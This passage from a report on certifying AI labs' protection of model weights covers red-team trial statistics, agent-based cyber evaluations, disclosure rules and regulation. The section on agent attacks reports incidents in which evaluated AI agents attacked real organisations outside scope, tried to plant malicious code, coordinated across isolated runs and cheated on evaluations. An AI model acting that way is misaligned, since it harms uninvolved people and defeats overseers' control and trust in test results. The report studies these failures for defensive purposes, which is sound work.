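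Measuring that percentage to within 10 points either way would take about 100 pairs, and even that is barely enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from none. Nobody has measured the correlation yet, so any value will be mainly a judgement for some time. A certifier should therefore show how the bound changes with the correlation, because a claim might hold at 0.05 but fail at 0.1.

### What the overlap between teams reveals

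The teams' lists of flaws provide another check. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of flaws in a system if two teams search it separately.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 4 on both lists. The first team found 4 of the second team's 10 flaws, which suggests that it finds about 40 percent of all flaws. If its 12 flaws are 40 percent of the total, there are 30:

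estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together the teams found 18 different flaws (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 remain unfound. The calculation is like the one with planted flaws, but it uses the second team's list instead, so nobody has to add a weakness to the lab's systems.

With such small numbers, one more or one fewer shared flaw changes the estimate a lot. It would be 40 if the lists had 3 flaws in common and 24 if they had 5.

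The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are easier, both teams will tend to find those, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. For example, a system might have 10 easy flaws that each team finds 80 percent of the time and 40 hard ones that each finds 10 percent of the time. On average, each team finds 12 flaws and the lists have 6.8 in common, so the estimated total is about 21. The two teams have found about 17 between them, which suggests that only 4 remain. The actual number is 33, nearly all of them hard to find, and a skilled attacker might look for those.

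The same error could have occurred in the university experiment by Lin and colleagues, where most of the professionals found the same two flaws. A comparison based mainly on those two would have made the professionals' search look far more complete than it was.

With more than two teams, a method by the statistician Anne Chao can estimate the minimum number of unfound flaws, even when some are harder to find than others. It uses the number of flaws that only one team found and the number that exactly two found. For example, if there are five teams, and 15 flaws were found by only one team and 5 by exactly two, the estimated minimum is 18 (⅘ × 15² ÷ (2 × 5)). The method can't account for flaws that none of the teams had any chance of finding.

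Different specialities can cause the opposite error, making the estimated number of unfound flaws too high. They make the trials more independent, but they also reduce the overlap between the teams' lists. If one team examines only software and the other only door locks, the lists have nothing in common and the formula divides by zero. To avoid this, the certifier can ask two teams from different firms to search the same server for the same length of time, and compare only those lists.

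An unfound flaw may not be enough to steal the weights, since an attacker may need several flaws in a row, or a limit on outgoing data may stop the theft. The estimate is most useful as a warning. If two teams fail to steal the weights but find almost entirely different flaws in the same system, neither has searched it thoroughly, and the lab shouldn't treat their failure as strong evidence that the weights are secure.

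### Few qualified teams, and each one a risk

At the higher levels, there may not be enough teams to follow this advice. For SL4, RAND calls for testers with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and many people with that experience learned their methods at the same few agencies. Suppose only three firms qualify, with a correlation of 0.2 between trials by the same firm. Even if the firms are independent of each other, their trials can't provide more evidence than 15 independent trials would (3 ÷ 0.2), however many they run. That is fewer than the 29 needed to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of theft is at most 10 percent.

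The EU rules allow for a shortage of testers. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire people who don't meet all the requirements if it records how it will reduce the resulting risks. This would be a poor solution for a certificate, because less experienced testers are also more likely to fail to break in. It would be more honest to certify the lab against a weaker attacker.

Each team also creates another way for the weights to leak. Testers may hold employee accounts and design documents, and by the end they may know how to break in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risk from outsiders who evaluate AI models, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, and AI companies have an interest in limiting what outsiders can see. But such a leak has happened before.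 In 2023, a Meta model appeared online after the company had shared it with approved outside researchers.

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access adds to each type of risk. They rate the added risk of theft as high for read access to a model's internals, including its weights. For access to the computers that run the model, they rate the added risk of theft as medium, but the added risks of stolen credentials and of access continuing after it should have ended as high. These ratings are indicative expert judgements about model evaluators. Intrusion testers may need less access to the model, but they learn more about how to attack the systems around it.

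Even honest testers can cause a leak if someone hacks them. In 2025, many businesses had connected a chatbot from the company Salesloft to their Salesforce customer databases. Hackers stole the chatbot's access tokens and used them to copy large volumes of the businesses' data. A red team's laptops would be an even better target for anyone who wanted a lab's weights.

Suppose each team has a 1 percent chance of leaking something that leads to a theft. With 29 teams, the chance of at least one such leak is about 25 percent. An exercise meant to show that one operation has at most a 10 percent chance of success would then be more likely to lead to a theft than such an operation. At 0.1 percent per team, the total chance is about 3 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the testers' own security has to be far better than the standard they are testing.

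Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff, recording their sessions, using physical security keys, letting access expire automatically and requiring outsiders to destroy data afterwards. The EU rules require bank testers to remove any backdoors, shut down their remote-control servers and securely delete stolen passwords. DORA also requires an independent assurance or audit of how the testers manage these risks, and insurance against misconduct and negligence.

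Some of these precautions would interfere with the test. Hurel and colleagues suggest environments that data can't leave, but a red team has to try to get data out. So the control team can instead let the dummy weights go only to a server that the certifier controls. The control team can record everything the testers do, as long as the lab's defenders don't see the recordings. It should compare every alarm with those recordings, because an alarm that doesn't match the testers' activity may come from a real attacker taking advantage of the exercise.

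Limiting what each team knows reduces the danger the teams pose and the correlation between them. For example, a team that starts from a supplier's update doesn't need the building plans, and a team that attacks the building doesn't need the source code. Such limits conflict with RAND's advice that testers at SL3 should be able to request any further access they need. A certifier could give that freedom to two or three carefully screened teams and have them work on computers that stay at the lab. The other teams would start with a single account or from outside.

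## Can AI agents supply the repeated trials?

Twenty-nine attacks by human teams with an OC3 budget would cost $29 million. An AI agent, a program in which an AI model runs commands and chooses the next step, can attack the same system a hundred times for less than one tester's annual salary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, runs such attacks on simulated company networks. These networks hold no model weights, but the same statistical reasoning applies to repeated attacks on them.

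One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the agent starts without a username or password, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

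A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 in 10 for a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's first reported result was 2 in 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The next table adds 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated like the earlier bounds but with a 2.5 percent error at each end. The last two rows are from a harder network.

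| Model | Network | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first result | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

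Ten runs are too few to settle much when the results are mixed. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview may be much better than the first, but two models that each succeed 45 percent of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of ten-run comparisons. Three successes in ten runs don't quite refute a claim that attackers succeed at most 10 percent of the time, because attackers with a success rate of exactly 10 percent would do at least that well in about 7 percent of ten-run tests. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the confidence interval for the success rate would narrow to 21 to 40 percent.

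### Twelve successes in twelve runs

By December the results were much more consistent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, and that AISI had expected no public model to finish in 2026.

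OpenAI's two newest models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short another run of GPT-6 Astra. AISI was right to exclude that run if the problem had nothing to do with how the attack was going.

The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A failed run may cost more because the agent uses its whole token allowance. If the allowance were 100 million tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, 29 failed runs would cost about $6,700. The 299 needed to rule out a 1 percent chance of success would cost about $69,000, compared with $299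 million for human teams at OC3.

### What repeated runs can measure at a lab

AISI has also let agents attack its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of AISI's research platform, which contained no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, and their goals included reaching other researchers' data. For less than £150, one model found a previously unknown attack route that combined five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens.

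A lab could put dummy weights in a similar copy of its system and use agents to check whether a change has weakened its defences. For example, it could run 50 attacks before installing new storage software and 50 afterwards. Suppose no agent steals the weights in the first batch and five do in the second. If the change had made no difference, all five thefts would fall in the second batch only about 3 percent of the time, so the lab should investigate the new software. Human testers are less suited to this comparison because they would remember the system from the first round.

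Agents can also start from far more places than human teams could. For example, ten runs from each of 30 starting points, such as accounts, servers and supplier updates, would make 300 runs. Ten failed attacks are too few to show that a starting point is secure, but any starting point from which agents succeed is a good one for human testers to examine.

Each agent run has a known cost, so agents could supply the curve that Littlewood and colleagues wanted, which shows the chance that a system remains secure after a given amount of effort. AISI already plots steps completed on The Last Ones against tokens used. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would improve further with more. If a lab stopped its agents at 10 million tokens, or about $23 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, their failure to break in would show little about an attacker willing to spend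 $200.

When agents succeed, their success rate sets a minimum for what real attackers could achieve. If a model steals the dummy weights in 40 percent of runs, anyone with the same model, tools, starting access and budget could do at least as well. They might do better with more money or a person guiding the agent, as AISI points out about its own tests. An agent's failure doesn't set a maximum, for the same reason that failures by weak human testers don't.

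The minimum applies only to attackers who can use the model without its safeguards, which AISI had disabled. A disgruntled lab employee might already have an unrestricted frontier model, and outsiders may not have to wait long for a comparable one. AISI found that two recent models with downloadable weights were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, although it cautions that this may not hold for the latest jumps in ability. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects downloadable models to reach the ability seen on Zero Energy during 2027, according to Diario TI.

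### Shared blind spots and missing defenders

All runs of one model share its blind spots, so by the earlier formula for correlated trials, many failures may provide little more evidence than one. Suppose a certifier had attacked Zero Energy 100 times with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026, and every run had failed. The formula for clean trials would put an upper bound of 3 percent on the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra, released four months later, succeeded every time, so the bound would have been accurate only for the older model and no use in assessing an attacker with the newer one.

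Using several models would help, since AISI found on its own platform that different models had different strengths. But an agent sends what it sees to the computers that run its model. If a competitor operates those computers, it would receive a description of the lab's weaknesses. The certifier could avoid this by running downloadable models on its own machines, but those models are weaker. The lab's own model may be stronger, but then the lab would supply both the attacker and the defence.

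The simulated networks also lack human defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines but no security team, and a setup error let the agents start further inside the network than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's warning that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

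A lab can partly fill this gap by installing its real alarms in the copy, as AISI did. A basic commercial alarm system missed everything the autonomous agents did there, but a more advanced one flagged some of it. Suppose agents steal the dummy weights in 40 of 100 runs, and the lab's staff need four hours to cut off an intruder. If the first alarm came more than four hours before the theft in 30 of those 40 runs, the staff could have stopped those 30 thefts, leaving a 10 percent chance of theft. This estimate assumes that the staff take every alarm seriously. It is also too low for an attacker who tells the agent to avoid detection.

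Someone also has to check each success, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations and an agent might reach the dummy weights through a fault in the copy that the real system doesn't have. Checking takes time. When AISI's agents reviewed source code, they produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. Sorting the reports took more staff time than either of the other methods AISI tried. Dummy weights make checking easier, because the certifier can see whether the file left the network and needs to study only the runs in which it did.

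Agents can't enter a building, and no exercise should let them try to recruit an employee. They can start from simulated access, but people still have to estimate how often attackers would gain that access. Agents therefore can't test most of the physical, supply-chain and human methods on RAND's list.

### When agents attack someone outside the test

Running hundreds of attacks also raises the risk that an agent will attack someone who never agreed to take part. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how this happened in July 2026, during 122 runs of a cyber evaluation with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but its maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents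 internet access, so they hadn't broken out of the test environment.

AI companies have had similar incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, a research non-profit, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

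Ten runs went out of bounds in AISI's incident. Nine of them were among the 43 runs made by Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five. The rate would probably be much lower with better controls, but even at 1 percent, a series of 300 runs would have a 95 percent chance of at least one incident.

The incidents suggest several rules for an exercise at a lab:

- **Closed network.** The agents attack a copy that has no connection to the internet. AISI ran Zero Energy this way. A server inside the closed network can stand in for the outside world and receive the dummy weights.
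- **Separate runs.** Each run starts from a fresh copy, with no shared storage. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Runs that share findings aren't separate trials.
- **Written scope.** AISI hadn't told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and an exercise should do so. But AISI also concluded that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits.
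- **Live monitoring.** Someone watches the runs and can stop them at once. AISI noticed its incident through general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began.
- **A way to give up.** Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules, and AISI thinks such tasks encourage rule-breaking. At a very secure lab, the task may really be impossible. An agent should therefore be able to report failure, but only after it has spent a minimum budget, so that the run still counts as a complete attempt.

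These rules make the test less realistic, since a closed copy has no real employees or suppliers to deceive. Stopping runs that break the rules can also bias the result, because the agents in those runs may be the most persistent. The certifier should publish how many runs it stopped and recalculate the success rate as if all of them had ended in theft.

### What RAND's budgets now buy

RAND's budgets date from 2024, and better agents let the same money buy a stronger attack. OC1's $1,000 was enough for a full run of ARTEMIS in the university experiment, and it would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OC3's $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 median runs. An amateur would still need to get into the network and obtain a model without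 safeguards, and a lab's defenders would try to stop the attack.

The price of undiscovered software flaws (zero-days) may change too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. At the same price per token, Astra's successful runs would also have cost substantially less than Sol's. Irregular sells such evaluations, so independent confirmation would be useful. If a criminal gang can find a flaw for a few thousand dollars, charging OC3 testers $500,000 for each flaw they are granted makes them too weak.

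It is more useful for a certifier to keep the attacker budgets RAND described in 2024 but let testers buy whatever a real attacker could buy today. Banning newer AI tools would make results comparable from year to year, but a pass would only show that the lab could stop gangs limited to 2024 tools. Allowing current tools makes SL3 harder to hold each year, even though its definition stays the same. A certificate should therefore name the dated kit the testers used, for example "OC3, December 2026 edition", including its permitted models and token budget. Labs can use the same agents to find and fix their flaws first, so a stronger attacker doesn't necessarily mean that fewer labs will pass.

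### How long a result should last

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long human experts would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If the February rate continued, task length would grow about sixfold in a year and 200-fold in three years, the usual interval between tests at nuclear plants and European banks. Although task length doesn't translate directly into the chance of stealing weights, and the trend may not last, a three-year certificate would be hard to defend.

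After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. Haigh said that the world of cyber had "fundamentally changed compared to a year ago", according to Anews. A certificate might sensibly last at most a year, and end sooner if the lab makes a major change to its systems or a much stronger model appears.

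The certifier has to define "much stronger" in advance. For example, a model could count as much stronger if it reliably completes a reference network that earlier models couldn't, as happened with Zero Energy. Waiting for a new product name could miss improvements, since Mythos Preview's results improved with a new checkpoint alone. When a model meets the definition, the certifier would repeat the agent runs at every certified lab within, say, two weeks. If the new model steals the dummy weights, the certifier suspends the certificate until the lab has fixed the weakness and passed again. If it fails, the certifier updates the date on the agent results but not on the human trials, because the new model's failure doesn't show what a human team could do with its help.

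Ideally the retest would happen before the model is released. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and according to Diario TI, OpenAI released it in the middle of that month, so similar early access might leave only a few days for a retest. The certifier would also need a steady supply of harder reference networks. Once models complete a network in every run, as both Astra models did with Zero Energy, the certifier can use it to tell that the next model is stronger only if that model finishes more quickly or cheaply.

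## What should the report contain, and who could rely on it?

Most people who rely on a certificate won't have seen the attacks behind it, and there is no agreed format for reporting them. The ten fields below are a proposed list of what an outsider would need to judge the result.

| Field | What it records | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Protection claim | Attacker class, period, definition of theft, tolerated probability, confidence | The weights are safe from everyone |
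| System version | Every location of the weights, with the date and reference copy of the software | The result covers a data centre that opened last month |
| Rules fixed in advance | Number of trials, pass mark, stopping rule, date of registration | A pass mark chosen after the results was the original one |
| Resources spent | Hours, purchases and AI tools each team used | A team that could spend $1 million did so |
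| Access granted | Accounts, documents and software flaws given to testers | Any outsider could repeat a theft that began with an employee's account |
| Coverage table | Each of RAND's 38 attack methods as tested, simulated or untested | The lab resisted bribery, when nobody tried it |
| Trials started | The outcome of each one: theft, failed attack or halted | The published trials were the only ones |
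| Departures from plan | Repairs, missing trials, replaced testers | Every team attacked the same system |
| Upper confidence bound | The bound for each starting point, and how it changes if trials are correlated | No thefts means no risk |
| Expiry date | The last valid day, and the events that end validity sooner | An old pass still applies |

Some fields are useful mainly for checking others. A reader who distrusts the certifier's arithmetic can recalculate the bound from the list of trials. If the rules allowed each team 10,400 hours but one team stopped after 2,000, the reader can leave out that team's failed attack and see whether the lab still passes.

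Two recent American laws require similar information in audit reports. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of a California law on AI auditors, whose reports must state the audit's scope, results and limitations. The limitations include anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access, so this section would cover some of the same information as a coverage table. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit report to describe the method, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. A red-team report should disclose conflicts too, including who chose and paid the testers. Neither law requires the report to give a number of attempts, because both concern audits of compliance and controls.

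### When a lab publishes only its passes

A report can be accurate in every field and still mislead if the lab keeps other exercises secret. Suppose a lab would lose its weights in half of all trials, and it commissions four single-trial exercises but publishes only a pass. The probability that all four teams steal the weights is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, so the lab has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

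Longer exercises make this harder, but not impossible. The next table gives the chance that at least one of four exercises has no thefts.

| Trials in each exercise | Lab that loses 20% of trials | Lab that loses 50% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% | 94% |
| 3 | 94% | 41% |
| 11 | 30% | 0.2% |

The 30 percent is the most worrying figure, because 11 clean trials look convincing. A lab that loses 20 percent of trials should pass a single exercise of this length only 9 percent of the time. If it can secretly try four times, its chance of passing at least once rises to 30 percent, so a certificate issued at 90 percent confidence justifies only about 70 percent.

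Registering every exercise in advance removes this advantage. The lab files each plan with an outside registrar before the first attack, and only registered exercises can count towards a certificate. Readers then see the results of all four exercises. The lab that fails each exercise half the time now has a 6 percent chance of a clean record, whereas without registration it had a 94 percent chance of at least one pass to show.

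The registrar has to keep the plan secret at first, since a public entry would warn the staff whose reactions the exercise is meant to test. It can publish the entry on a date fixed in the plan, whether or not the lab has sent in a result. Readers should treat an exercise with no reported result as if the red team had stolen the weights, so that the lab gains nothing by withholding the result.

A lab can still run private exercises for practice. But it might learn from them which red-team firms are weakest, and that is another reason for the certifier to choose teams at random.

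Registration also fails if the lab can relabel a theft as a halted trial that doesn't count. Suppose the plan allows one theft in 18 trials. If the lab can relabel one theft and run a replacement trial, a lab that would lose its weights in 20 percent of trials passes 24 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. The plan should therefore define which events halt a trial, and the certifier should decide whether one has occurred.

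### A specimen report for an SL3 claim

Lab X and its results are invented. It claims SL3, which concerns both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, so its exercise has two arms, each a set of trials with the same starting point and rules. In the insider arm, two testers play a dishonest researcher for four weeks. In the external arm, a ten-person team attacks from outside for six months. Both arms use trial plans designed to show, with 90 percent confidence, that attackers succeed at most 20 percent of the time.

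| Field | Insider arm | External arm |
|---|---|---|
| Protection claim | A dishonest researcher succeeds in at most 20% of four-week attempts | An OC3 gang succeeds in at most 20% of six-month attempts |
| Definition of theft | At least 3% of the dummy weights leave, in usable form | The same |
| System version | All research and customer-service clusters on 1 February 2027 | The same, plus offices |
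| Rules fixed in advance | Registered 15 January 2027; 18 completed trials, at most one theft | Registered 15 January 2027; 11 completed trials, no thefts |
| Resources spent | 5,700 hours | 30,600 hours and $2.4 million in purchases |
| Access granted | Researcher's account and laptop with its security key | Design documents and one software flaw per team |
| Coverage table | 14 methods tested, 4 simulated, 20 untested | 19 methods tested, 6 simulated, 13 untested |
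| Trials started | 19: one theft, 17 failed attacks, one halted by a power failure | 3: all failed attacks |
| Departures from plan | Lab repaired the flaw behind the theft; later teams could try it in an isolated copy | Eight planned trials haven't started, for lack of qualified teams |
| Upper bound at 90% confidence | Just under 20% if trials are independent | 54% |
| Expiry date | 31 July 2028, or after a major change to the system or a much stronger AI model | No certificate issued |

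The insider arm passes, and the certifier could publish this statement:

> In 18 completed trials, testers acting as a dishonest researcher stole the dummy weights once. If the trials were independent, this shows with 90 percent confidence that such a person would succeed in at most 20 percent of four-week attempts on the system as it stood on 1 February 2027. The claim doesn't cover administrators or the methods listed as untested.

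The report must state the condition about independence because the lab only just passed. A correlation of 0.05 between trials would raise the bound to about 25 percent under a standard model of correlated results. If the halted trial would have ended in a theft, the lab would have lost two of 19 trials, and the bound would be about 26 percent. The certifier should print both figures beside the main one. A more cautious certifier would have planned for some correlation and required more trials.

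The bound describes the system before the repair, so the current one is probably safer, but nobody has measured by how much.

The certifier can also state that three outside teams tried to steal the weights and failed, as long as it reports the 54 percent figure alongside that result. It can't certify that criminal gangs succeed at most 20 percent of the time. A lab that would lose its weights to half of all outside teams would still stop all three teams one time in eight. Even if RAND's "likely" is read as loosely as possible, to mean that more than half of attacks fail, the lab would need to stop four teams out of four to show this at the same confidence.

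For the same reason, the certifier can't state that Lab X meets SL3, which covers gangs as well as insiders. Pooling the two arms would give one theft in 21 trials and a bound of about 17 percent. This is lower than either arm's own bound, but it applies only to a mixture of six insider attacks for every external one.

Lab X could still finish the external arm by completing the eight trials left in the registered plan, but a single theft would mean failure. The trials would cost up to $8 million in purchases and another $5 million in wages at $60 an hour. They would also have to finish before changes to the system made the first three trials irrelevant.

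Requiring a pass in both arms is demanding even for a good lab. If the true chance of theft is 5 percent in each arm, the lab's chances of passing them are 77 and 57 percent, so it passes both only about 44 percent of the time. Using two tests doesn't require stricter confidence levels, though. If the true chance of theft in either arm is at or above the limit, the lab has at most about a 10 percent chance of passing that arm, and therefore of passing both.

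### A full report and a public attestation

The certifier can write a full report for the lab and the regulator, and a short attestation for everyone else. The full report on Lab X, if published, would help a thief, who could learn how one pair of testers stole the dummy weights and which alarms failed to go off. But if the lab kept the whole report secret and there were no attestation, outsiders would have to take the lab's word for the result.

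| Subject | Full report | Public attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and expiry | Complete wording | The same wording |
| Trials | A timeline of each one | Number started, with the outcomes |
| The theft | Every step, with the flaw it used | The starting access, such as a researcher's account |
| Defences | Which alarms worked and how quickly | Nothing |
| Coverage | All 38 methods | RAND's nine categories, with anything the claim excludes |
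| Testers | Names and qualifications | How many firms took part, and who chose and paid them |
| System version | Exact software and locations | Date and general description |

If the published attestation lists only categories, readers who see that part of "physical access" remains untested won't know whether this means one office or the main data centre. The full report has to specify which, and the certifier can confirm publicly whether the tests covered every place that holds the weights.

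Existing schemes divide information this way. The public description of the attackers that American nuclear plants must repel omits their exact number. The attestation after a European bank test confirms that the test followed the rules but needn't mention whether the testers reached their targets. A lab's public attestation has to state the test's result, because people would rely on it as evidence of that result.

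The Illinois act has the most detailed rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The company must keep the complete report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

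Under these rules, state officials can ask for the report, but the company may make the same redactions in their copy, so they might never see how a team stole the weights. The company could also argue that the number of thefts is sensitive. The certifier's contract should therefore list the facts that the company may never remove, including the claim, the number of trials, the outcomes and the expiry date.

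Regulators also need a secure place to read the full report, because an office holding every lab's reports would be a valuable target for spies. The Illinois act lets companies require auditors to work on site and limit what they copy. Regulators could read red-team reports under similar conditions.

If the testers succeed, publishing the result immediately could invite real attackers to try the same attack. The certifier could give the lab up to 90 days to make repairs and list the result as pending in the register until then. The deadline has to be firm, or a lab could delay publication of a bad result indefinitely by never finishing its repairs.

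### Who could use the result in December 2026?

None of the main American and European schemes prescribes an exercise like Lab X's, and only the EU's code of practice calls for test attacks on the systems that protect weights.

| Scheme | Independent check | Attack testing of weight security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Regular external security reviews | Yes, red-teaming of network and physical access | Voluntary |
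| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance | No | Audit duty starts in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | No | Registration compulsory from 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit in the final version | Not among its main duties | Starts in January 2027 |
| White House accord | External auditor or evaluator | No | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security. According to ASIS International, a security professionals' association, providers should get regular independent security reviews and use frequent red-teaming to check network and physical access and find gaps. They should also run competitive bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. To address insider threats, the code includes background checks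 on people who might gain access to unreleased model parameters, and training in how to recognise a threat.

A provider could use Lab X's exercise to meet part of this. But red-teaming meant to find gaps needn't produce a success rate, so a provider could probably also meet it with a few short tests and no pass mark. Someone who learns that a lab follows the code therefore still doesn't know how often attackers would steal its weights.

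Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it that month as the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit. The audit duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", and the auditor checks compliance each year.

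The auditor can do all this without anyone attacking the lab. But if a company's framework promised registered red-team exercises, the auditor would have to check that the company kept that promise. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company whose framework promised exercises might break this rule if it publicised one pass and hid three exercises in which the red team stole the weights.

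Under the Illinois act, a company can't make an auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, so a bonus for stealing the dummy weights should go to a red team that is separate from the auditor. The act also counts theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report a theft that would show outsiders its certificate was wrong.

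**New York and California.** New York's legislature first passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the main duties shared by the Illinois, California and New York laws. Developers must publish a framework, issue transparency reports, report serious incidents and register with the state, but the list doesn't include attack testing. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

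California has since passed two laws about auditors. One of them, AB 1405, will bar unregistered people from 2029 onward from selling audits of the internal controls that AI companies need in order to comply with state law. Testers might have to register if their exercise counts as such an audit. A registered auditor can't evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed a lab's alarms couldn't certify them. The auditor also can't assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the same systems at the lab in the previous 12 months, unless the auditor is an accounting firm that follows its own profession's rules.

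The other California law creates state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations. No company has to hire one or undergo an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law may matter most in court. If someone sues an AI company for harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. If California adopted a standard for red-team exercises, a lab might be able to present its report as this kind of evidence.

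**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as corporate self-policing. The agreement has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording of each layer, and none mentions model weights or test attacks. The security concern the agreement mentions is that a company's models might hack someone else.

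According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single way of testing, but the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. They could adopt a format for red-team reports without waiting for a new law. The board committees could also use a full report right away, since they oversee repairs and can demand more trials if there is as little evidence as in Lab X's external arm.

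More demanding rules may follow. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license organisations to audit large frontier developers, according to DLA Piper. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines three ways to enforce security standards at AI companies. Only the government-enforced approach, which would require a new law from Congress, includes independent government penetration testing. The industry-led approach relies on outside audits and vulnerability scans, but also includes a public registry of certified companies, which would be a natural place to list every exercise and its outcome.

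## How far can exercises support the two highest levels?

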